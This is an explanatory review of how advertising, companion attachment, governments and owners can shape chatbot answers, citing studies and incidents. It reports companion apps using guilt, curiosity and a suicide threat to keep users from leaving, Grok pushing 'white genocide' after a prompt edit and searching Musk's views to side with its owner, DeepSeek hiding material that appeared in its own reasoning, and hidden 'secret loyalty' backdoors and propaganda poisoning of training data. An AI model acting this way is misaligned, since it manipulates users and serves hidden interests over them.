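Running advertisements on separate software does not rule out every way that advertising could influence a chatbot's answers. If OpenAI were choosing between two versions of its model, the one that more often turned conversations towards shopping would bring in more advertising revenue, even if it had no access to the advertisements. OpenAI says that it doesn't optimise for time spent and that it ranks users' trust above revenue, which would rule out choosing a model for that reason. Outsiders can't verify this because they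 don't see how the company makes these decisions.

Whether users can notice commercial influence depends on its form. People can usually recognise a labelled box below an answer, and the experiments in which they overlooked advertising mostly involved promotion written into the text. A small bias in the answer itself is as hard to notice as the bias in the phone company's sales reply.

Competition therefore discourages advertising that users can see. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing advertising for a product that users had asked about reduced their trust in the AI, and a survey in which 27% of 1,000 American users said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but it did not publish those measures, and the test had then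 been running for less than seven weeks. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, however, people rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible than replies without any. If these results hold in the market, a company that labels its advertising honestly will lose some trust that it could have kept by slanting replies secretly, at least until someone exposed it.

However, a secret arrangement with advertisers could be very expensive if exposed. A former employee or a leaked document could reveal it, and users could move to Claude or another competitor within minutes. Even without a leak, people may sense that something is wrong, as the users of Velez and colleagues' chatbot did. The critics' argument is therefore fairly weak as a prediction that ChatGPT will start praising whoever pays most, but much stronger as a warning about small changes that raise revenue slightly and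 that nobody inside the company has to think of as corruption.

### What the advertisements pay for

Without advertising, somebody else has to pay for the computing power that free users consume. *Monetizing Intelligence* models a company that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. With subscriptions alone, the company offers nothing useful to the people who would pay least, because they bring in little money and a good cheap plan would tempt higher-paying customers to downgrade. Advertising makes these people profitable to serve, so some of them gain a useful chatbot.

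In the model, advertising can benefit free users while leaving customers on all the higher plans worse off. It makes the middle plans less useful, so customers will pay less for quality there and the company supplies less of it. Subscribers to the best plan then have a worse alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

A limit on advertising can leave consumers as a whole better off than either a ban or no limit, because some advertising still pays for free service while the cheaper plans remain useful. These results depend on the assumption that advertising makes a chatbot less useful, either by slanting its advice or by making people reluctant to trust it and share information with it. The model also includes only one company, so it cannot show whether an ad-free competitor would keep subscription prices down.

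## Companions and emotional attachment

A companion can talk to the same person every evening for months, whereas a shopping assistant may talk to a customer only once. Many people worry that this regular contact gives unusual power to the company that owns the companion, or to a government that controls the company. They argue that users become attached to a companion, that attachment leads them to confide in it and trust it, that trust makes them easier to influence, and that the owner can use that influence for its own ends.

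Suppose the widower who couldn't face paperwork had talked to a companion every night for six months before it recommended the Plus contract. If the argument is right, he would be more likely to buy Plus than if an unfamiliar chatbot had recommended it in the same words. There is good evidence that people become attached to chatbots and that companies try to profit from this, but very little that attachment would make him more likely to buy.

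### How people become attached

Surveys find strong bonds between people and the AI companions they have chosen. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that active users of the companion app Replika rate it as closer and more supportive than a close friend. But these users may have been inclined to bond with the app before they started using it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that people's perceptions of their own companion strongly predicted how they saw an unfamiliar chatbot not designed for companionship.

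In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly varied a chatbot's warmth to find out what the chatbot itself contributes. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text. The researchers identified a pattern in these numbers that goes with relationship-seeking replies, such as jokes, claims to have feelings and signs of interest in the user's life. They created five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B: two with the pattern added at different strengths, two with it subtracted at different strengths to make the model cold and formal, and one unaltered. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its manner, whereas they might have been able to if the manner had come from an instruction.

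For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Each week they rated from 0 to 100 how sad they felt when the conversations ended. People with a warm version scored 6 points higher than people with a cold one, and the gap widened over the month. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Developers who train a model on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much users will like a warm model over time.

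Attachment was highest when the model's warmth was set to half strength, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as theirs at 0.28 of full strength, so ordinary assistants are already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. But users of warm versions were not clearly more likely to do so than users of cold ones. The evidence that warmth causes attachment therefore comes mainly from people's reports of their feelings, which can be hard to interpret. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 21 of the 45 people whose attachment scores had risen denied that they had become emotionally attached.

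The results of a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were less alarming. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. After a week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. By the end, people who heard the expressive voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed, and people assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own. Both comparisons adjust for how long each person used ChatGPT, which the assigned voice and topic affected, so they are less reliable than a direct comparison of the randomly assigned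 groups.

Heavier users in the trial ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, but they did not randomly assign the amount of use, so heavy use may not have caused any of these outcomes.

### Confiding and trusting

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth raised participants' comfort with sharing personal information by only 2.5 points out of 100, perhaps because that comfort was already high, at 68 on average. The topic made more difference. In the first week, people assigned to discuss emotional matters were 4 points more comfortable sharing than those assigned to discuss politics, and in the fourth week they were 9 points more comfortable. An owner who wants users to confide may therefore gain more by getting them to talk about their feelings than by making the companion friendlier.

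Familiarity also seems to strengthen attachment. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. From day to day, they felt closer to the chatbot, described their conversations as more intimate and became more willing to take its advice. Participants whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations felt no closer to it than the others did. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

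Participants also rated the chatbot as more competent and useful each day, so they may have taken its advice because earlier advice had helped, rather than because they felt close to it. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so some of the changes could come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants' average trust in the new chatbot service rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 over the four weeks in which they got used to it.

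Some people confide a great deal in AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a survey in which a third of American teenagers had chosen an AI companion over a person for an important or serious conversation. A companion's owner can use what people confide even if they have no special bond with the AI, since models with a sales goal readily present a stranger's money troubles as a reason to buy.

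### Whether attachment makes people easier to influence

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that emotional attachment to a companion makes people easier to persuade. A direct test would randomly assign people a warm or a cold companion for several weeks, have both companions make the same case for a product or policy, and compare how persuasive they were. None of the trials described here did this, so the evidence comes from experiments that tested something similar.

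Friendliness alone can make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain judged an invented city's budget for flood risks. Experts recommended the budget, and an assistant then argued that it was too high. A neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, than one that added praise and emojis or one that explained its arguments with references to the person's job or hobbies. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the neutral one.

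In a study by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted the assistant's competence moved further towards its view, while people who trusted it emotionally moved less. The researchers measured trust only after the conversation, so they can't tell whether trust caused the difference. A single session with a few emojis is also a poor approximation of six months of companionship.

Starting with small talk may make a conversational AI more persuasive. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) found that participants changed their attitudes to their eating habits more when the conversation began with an icebreaker, but only if they also saw a second AI agent being persuaded by the argument.

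Velez and colleagues came closer to testing a long acquaintance, though they used a general assistant instead of a companion. Even after four weeks of using it, participants hardly responded to its hidden campaign on basic income. In the third week, the researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they instructed to present social media favourably to some participants and in a balanced way to the rest. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A familiar assistant can therefore persuade people who are discussing the subject with it, but nobody compared it with an unfamiliar one.

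Akbulut and colleagues ended their five-day study with a task in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. People whose chatbot had remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot had not, but no more of its impossible ones. The two groups felt equally close to the chatbot, so closeness cannot explain this difference.

The clearest change of belief in any of these trials was about AI itself. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who used a warm version of the AI for a month scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 on the belief that AI is really conscious than those who used a cold version. A single conversation had no such effect. The warm versions claimed to have feelings and experiences, so it isn't surprising that some people came to take these claims more seriously. This doesn't show that the same people would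 trust a companion's advice on a purchase, such as a phone contract. Warmth also raised participants' self-reported reliance on the AI, which included acting on its advice, but only by 2.7 points.

### Guilt and curiosity at goodbye

For companies, a more immediate use of people's attachment to companions is to keep users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving.

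PolyBuzz did this in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss, saying that the companion would suffer alone, and describing the companion as physically holding the user back.

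De Freitas and colleagues then tested these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, imagined that it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

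| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's claim that such replies raise engagement "by up to 14×" is true only for the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, an increase of 82 seconds.

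The promise of one more thing kept participants talking because it made them curious. The other replies angered some people, who wrote more but did not stay longer, probably because they were telling Jessie off. Many others were polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. Guilt did not explain it either, perhaps because people feel little guilt towards a chatbot they have known for 15 minutes.

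Replies that hinted at something left unsaid kept people longest and caused the least resentment. They did not make people any more likely to want to quit the app, so competition will do little to discourage them. Begging and grabbing made people want to quit and left them more inclined to warn others about the app, so a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to avoid those replies.

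These results are good evidence that a companion can delay a user's departure, but attachment explains little of the effect. The participants had no prior relationship with Jessie, and in a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer or more intimate relationship might strengthen other tactics, particularly those that rely on guilt.

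A company can earn more from advertisements and subscriptions by keeping users in conversation longer, even if their opinions don't change. Longer conversations also create more opportunities for persuasion, though in the experiment by Velez and colleagues the extra opportunities made no difference.

### Selling the relationship

Companion apps most visibly sell their users more of the companion. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) went through five popular apps as a new user in November 2025, first without paying and then with a subscription. All five had their own virtual currency, which makes it harder to see how much real money users are spending. Linky, Paradot and Replika scored the user's relationship with a character in levels, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy". Paradot announced that the character was forming memories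 of the user, then asked for an upgrade before showing those memories. In Replika, the companion appeared in the background of the subscription page and expressed pleasure when the user bought something for it.

When the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the companions expressed sadness or asked why. Nomi's reply included, "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". The researchers sent each app only one such message, so the test can't establish how often companions respond this way.

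Longer relationships can involve more pressure. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion would get angry and block her, and she had to pay after using up her free messages trying to win him back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said. Another participant's companion threatened to kill himself if she left. A different user had based that character on a mentally ill man in a novel, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from anything the company planned.

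Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these products to hold on to their users. The business model makes this plausible, but interviews with users can't establish what designers intended. A model trained on romantic fiction may well produce jealous scenes without anyone asking for them. That would matter under a definition of manipulation that requires intention, though the woman who paid to end a quarrel lost the same money either way.

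There is little evidence on whether attached users buy more. Rauh and colleagues recorded what the apps offered but not how many people bought it, and Chen and Hiniker had few participants, some of them recruited because they had written publicly about their relationships. A link between attachment and spending would also be hard to interpret, because people may become attached to something after paying for it. There is even less evidence that companions can sell other companies' products. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement whenever the researchers opened a chat, but the character did not recommend the product. The experiments in which a chatbot did recommend things, such as novels or clothes, used assistants that were new to the customers.

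### When the owner changes the companion

A company's power over people attached to its AI companions is easiest to see when it takes a companion away. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role play, a feature that many users had paid for. The app and their accounts still worked, but many felt their partner had turned cold or become someone else. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compares users' Reddit posts from before and after the change. Expressions of mourning, words associated with poor mental health, anger at the company and demands for refunds all became more common. A month after the change, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before it.

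OpenAI faced a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. GPT-4o was the model whose flattering update the company had withdrawn that April. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. "I am in full grief mode today," wrote one user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning, though other users complained only that the new model reasoned badly. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers, then retired it in February 2026 (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026).

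Researchers call such events natural experiments because an outside change affects many people at once, as an experimenter's intervention would. But neither event had a control group, and the people who post about a change are likely to be those it upset most. The posts show that some users suffered, but not what share did.

Both cases show that a company can distress its users by changing a product. Companion users are also less protected than users of ordinary chatbots by the ease of switching to a competitor, because a companion's personality depends on a model that the company controls. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), which is about users in China who lost companions when national AI rules changed, cites research in which people who had moved a companion to another service doubted that it was still the same one.

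Users had some power too, since both companies partly reversed their decisions. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers. This may be the largest known case of a company charging people to keep a chatbot they were attached to, although nobody has shown how many subscribed for that reason. Neither company used the attachment to change what people believed about anything else. The clearest effect of the attachment on behaviour was that users campaigned against the company's decision.

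### What lonely users gain

Many people use companions because they help. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the manipulative goodbyes, earlier found that talking to a companion reduces loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of those studies, participants talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants also described being comforted on a bad day, and that comfort has value even if a company charges for it.

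The evidence that the relief lasts is weaker. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, people with warm versions were no less lonely, anxious or depressed than people with cold ones. In the OpenAI and MIT trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly on average, but so did the time people spent with others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

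These results are compatible, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without making a person less lonely a month later. Kirk and colleagues also studied a cross-section of British adults, most of whom had little need for a companion. An average over such a group could hide a lasting benefit for isolated people.

AI companions may make other people seem less rewarding. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. People who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering AI came to find contact with those close to them more of an effort. The researchers attribute this to flattery, which offers understanding without the work that friends require. A companion that sometimes disagreed might therefore do less damage.

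The comfort also doesn't depend on the tactics apps use to keep people from leaving. Flourish made no emotional appeals when its 200 simulated users left. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Unlike the other five apps, it sold no premium extras at the time of the audit.

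## Influence by governments and owners

A chatbot's owner can change what it says about a war, an election or the government. Governments can influence those answers through laws, through their purchases, or by filling the web with text that models absorb. Some of these methods are well documented, while others are so far only feared. Their effect on opinions may be small, because even an openly persuasive conversation usually moves political views by several points on a 100-point scale, and hidden persuasion has moved them much less.

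### China's content rules

China places the most explicit legal duties on chatbot providers. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. The measures also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to that public.

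A Chinese developer could therefore release a less restricted model abroad, but the restrictions seem to remain in models released there. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on Taiwan's sovereignty, cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoided politically sensitive questions in several languages. Other models trained on R1's output began to avoid them too. A filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused that, so at least part of the restriction must come from training.

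The clearest comparison between countries comes from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which reports a test of ten models using requests that were identical except that the activity concerned China, a foreign country or a fictional one. Models developed in China were much more likely to refuse when the activity concerned China. General caution about politics cannot explain this difference. Refusal also depended more on whether a request involved mobilising people than on whether it criticised the government. The models often refused to help organise even peaceful activities supporting the government.

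*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few refusals. More often, the model's final answer left out or reframed material that appeared in its displayed reasoning, particularly when the question mentioned the Chinese government. This is harder to notice than a refusal, because someone who read only the answer would not know that anything was missing.

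A model may refuse political requests because of censorship or to avoid helping propagandists. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates the two motives using 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, for example that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Ten of the 19 models complied with requests about these claims almost as often as with requests about harmless ones, with a gap of less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%). *InfoOps Bench* concludes that political censorship partly explains the reluctance of the two Chinese developers' models.

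Western models withhold political information too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. Models from all three groups refused to answer or omitted information, mostly in ways tailored to the developer's home audience.

These studies document that Chinese models restrict discussion of China, but they can't show that the 2023 rules caused any particular refusal. A model may have learned to refuse from training text that was already censored, or its developer may have restricted it more than the law requires.

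### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The United States government has used its buying power to try to influence language models. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output, but national security systems can be exempt.

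Trump's executive order barring federal spending on "woke" AI does not regulate what chatbots tell the public. It states that the federal government should be reluctant to regulate how privately sold AI models work, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). At the signing, however, Trump encouraged all American companies to join him in rejecting "poisonous Marxism" in technology.

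In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Companies that want federal contracts must measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, Digital Policy Alert records. Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that companies evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

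Critics have reason to fear that the order will also affect ordinary users, since a developer may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government. But nobody seems to have compared a public chatbot's answers before and after the order to check.

The order also shows why no model can be neutral on every question. It gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma that models must not favour. Some Americans agree with that description, while others regard such policies as ordinary fairness, so a model that adopts either description takes a side. The same problem arises when a chatbot refers to Taiwan, because people disagree about whether it is fair to call it a country, a province of China or a self-governing island.

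Developers can treat similar political requests alike, so that a model that writes a satirical poem about one party's leader will also write one about the other's. Researchers can test for this consistency without first agreeing on the right answer to every political question. Other approaches are harder to keep neutral. Giving both sides equal space makes the side with less evidence look stronger than it is, and weighing the evidence requires someone to decide which experts to trust. Declining to answer can also help one side, as when a model won't discuss Tiananmen Square, which is what the Chinese government wants.

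### Grok and Elon Musk

A chatbot's owner can change its answers without needing a law or contract. Grok, the chatbot owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on his social network, X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one that asked for a baseball player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025). Musk, who was born in South Africa, had earlier accused some of its leaders of pushing for a genocide of white people, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

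xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company then published Grok's prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring. It had blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February, The Decoder (2025) noted.

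According to xAI, a single edit changed Grok's political answers within hours. xAI did not say publicly who made the edit, and there is no proof that Musk knew about it. People noticed at once because the instruction worked so badly and because anyone could read Grok's replies on X. An edit that slanted only private answers to questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for months.

In July 2025, Grok 4 showed that an owner's opinions can shape a model's answers even if nobody asks the model to consider them. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the new model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. According to The Decoder, it also looked up Musk's views when asked about abortion and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of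 mango.

xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduced, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompts to stop this. If the explanation is right, the model had inferred whose side to take from knowing who built it. A user who wanted independent advice was no better off for the lack of an instruction.

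### State media in training data

Governments can also influence models made by companies they do not control, because those models learn from the web. The most thorough evidence comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for runs of five words shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% matched.

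To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that the state-scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text, so additional training in Chinese does not fully explain the change. This experiment is the best evidence of causation, although it used a small model from 2023 and a high concentration of propaganda.

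Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues compared those models' answers in different languages. Nine people who did not know which language each answer came from judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models answering in a country's own language were also more favourable to its government where the press was less free. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the comparison with current models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. These correlations could have other explanations. People who write in a language spoken mainly under an authoritarian government may praise that government out of conviction or fear, and a model would learn from their writing as well as from state newspapers.

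*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplied only 0.19% of the pages in a widely used collection of English web pages for training AI in 2025. But 93% of those state media pages came from outlets whose editorial line the state controls, up from 39% in 2013. That share has risen steeply since 2024, mainly because independent public broadcasters and other publishers blocked the software that collects web pages, while controlled outlets mostly did not. State media's share of pages is much higher in smaller languages, at 17.8% for Uyghur and 7.8% for Belarusian, and about three fifths of those state media pages come from controlled outlets.

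A government can influence AI this way without planning to. China was scripting newspaper articles for human readers long before chatbots existed, and Brandon Stewart, who worked on the *Nature* study, told Princeton that the influence on models is sometimes unintentional. The researchers warn that governments now have a stronger reason to try deliberately.

### Websites written for chatbots

Some propagandists already say that they aim to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) described a network of websites called Pravda that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them; one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors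 a day, according to The Decoder. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its test questions, using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, run from Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 21 supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but just four of them used it to back up the claim.

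Nearly all of the 34 citations came in response to very specific prompts, on subjects such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so that a chatbot searching the web finds mostly propaganda. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, its sites should also appear in answers to broad questions.

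That argument is weaker than it sounds, because propagandists who want chatbots to cite them have reason to write about things nobody else covers. They can even create a gap in coverage by inventing an event, as Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge. Their findings are better evidence about who is exposed. Someone who asks an ordinary question about the war in Ukraine will get an answer based on plenty of reliable reporting. The risk is greatest for people who have already come across an obscure rumour and want to check it.

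Later tests support this. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics that mainstream media had not covered and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

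| Test | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories from the Pravda network | 33% repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Broad and very specific Kremlin claims | 5% supported them |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported them |
| NPR | Recent false stories from three countries | About 25% did not clearly debunk them |
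| GDI | Topics without mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |
| Greene and Shapiro | Narratives the Kremlin was promoting | Under 10% agreed with them |

The results range from 5% to 71% mostly because the researchers asked about different things. Greene and Shapiro's figure is probably the best guide for a typical user, given the size of their sample, and the rate was even lower when they asked ordinary news questions. Only NPR compared chatbots with search engines. It found that the chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search results did, although the AI summaries that search engines display did so less often.

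Openly state-run media may influence AI assistants' answers more than disguised websites do. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The disguised websites of the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to these sources, and most of the rest led to overt Russian state media and institutions.

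These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the main explanation in Latvia. They also didn't become more common as the election approached, which one might expect in a coordinated campaign. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants select sources in Russian. The answers were generally factual but seldom mentioned that a source belonged to a state. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) likewise found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbots' answers about the invasion of Ukraine, across five languages.

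### Slant, intent and secret loyalty

A lopsided answer is weak evidence that anybody intended it. If a chatbot praises a president more warmly in one language than in another, someone may have instructed it to. But the training text in that language may also be more favorable, the search software may rank that country's newspapers higher, or the people who rated the model's replies may have shared an opinion. Comparing matched requests can rule out some of these causes, but it cannot establish what the developer intended. That requires something like a leaked instruction, an employee's testimony, or a sudden change in answers right after a government demanded it. In Grok's case, xAI confirmed that there had been an instruction.

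A model could also pass every test of balance and still favour someone. Researchers worry about "secret loyalties", where a developer, a government or a rogue employee trains a model to serve one party's interests and hides this from everyone else. Such a model might answer nearly all questions fairly and favour that party only when it mattered, for instance in the last days of a close election. Reading the system prompt would not reveal the preference, because training would have spread it across billions of numbers inside the model. The idea is technically plausible, since researchers have trained experimental models that behave normally until a particular cue appears, but there is no confirmed case in a public chatbot.

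### Companions

Secret influence would be even harder to detect in an AI companion. Greene and Shapiro could put thousands of questions to a public assistant because it gives a new user much the same answers as anyone else. A companion's replies depend on months of shared history that a researcher cannot easily recreate, and they leave no public record. Strangers exposed Grok's fault by reading its posts on X, but if a companion told a million users, each in different words, that voting was pointless, each user might think it was just their own companion's mood.

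Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, considers companion apps a particular risk because people talk to the same virtual partner for so long, InternetUA reported. This is an expert's judgement about what could happen, and Demos analysed answers from general AI models. No confirmed case of a state steering users' opinions through a companion app appears to be public, but the audits described above examined assistants and search tools and would not have found one.

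The documented influence of states on companions is through open regulation. China's 2023 rules cover any text-generating chatbot offered to the Chinese public, including companions, and China has since added rules for human-like chatbots. Companions there must avoid certain subjects with every user. This could affect what users think, though it differs from singling out a lonely user and trying to change their opinions. For example, a companion could influence a user without arguing for anything by changing the subject whenever they complain about the police.

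Governments also have a well-established legal power to obtain conversations. A court can order a company to hand over chats it has stored, and deleting a chat does not always prevent this. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under that order ended in September.

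Records of conversations with an AI companion could be far more revealing than the Facebook likes that Cambridge Analytica wanted, because people tell a companion outright about an affair, illegal drug use or their opinion of the government. An official who obtained these records could prosecute or blackmail the user without having to persuade them of anything. For a dissident, or someone whose relationships are illegal where they live, this is probably more dangerous than a change in the political views the companion expresses.

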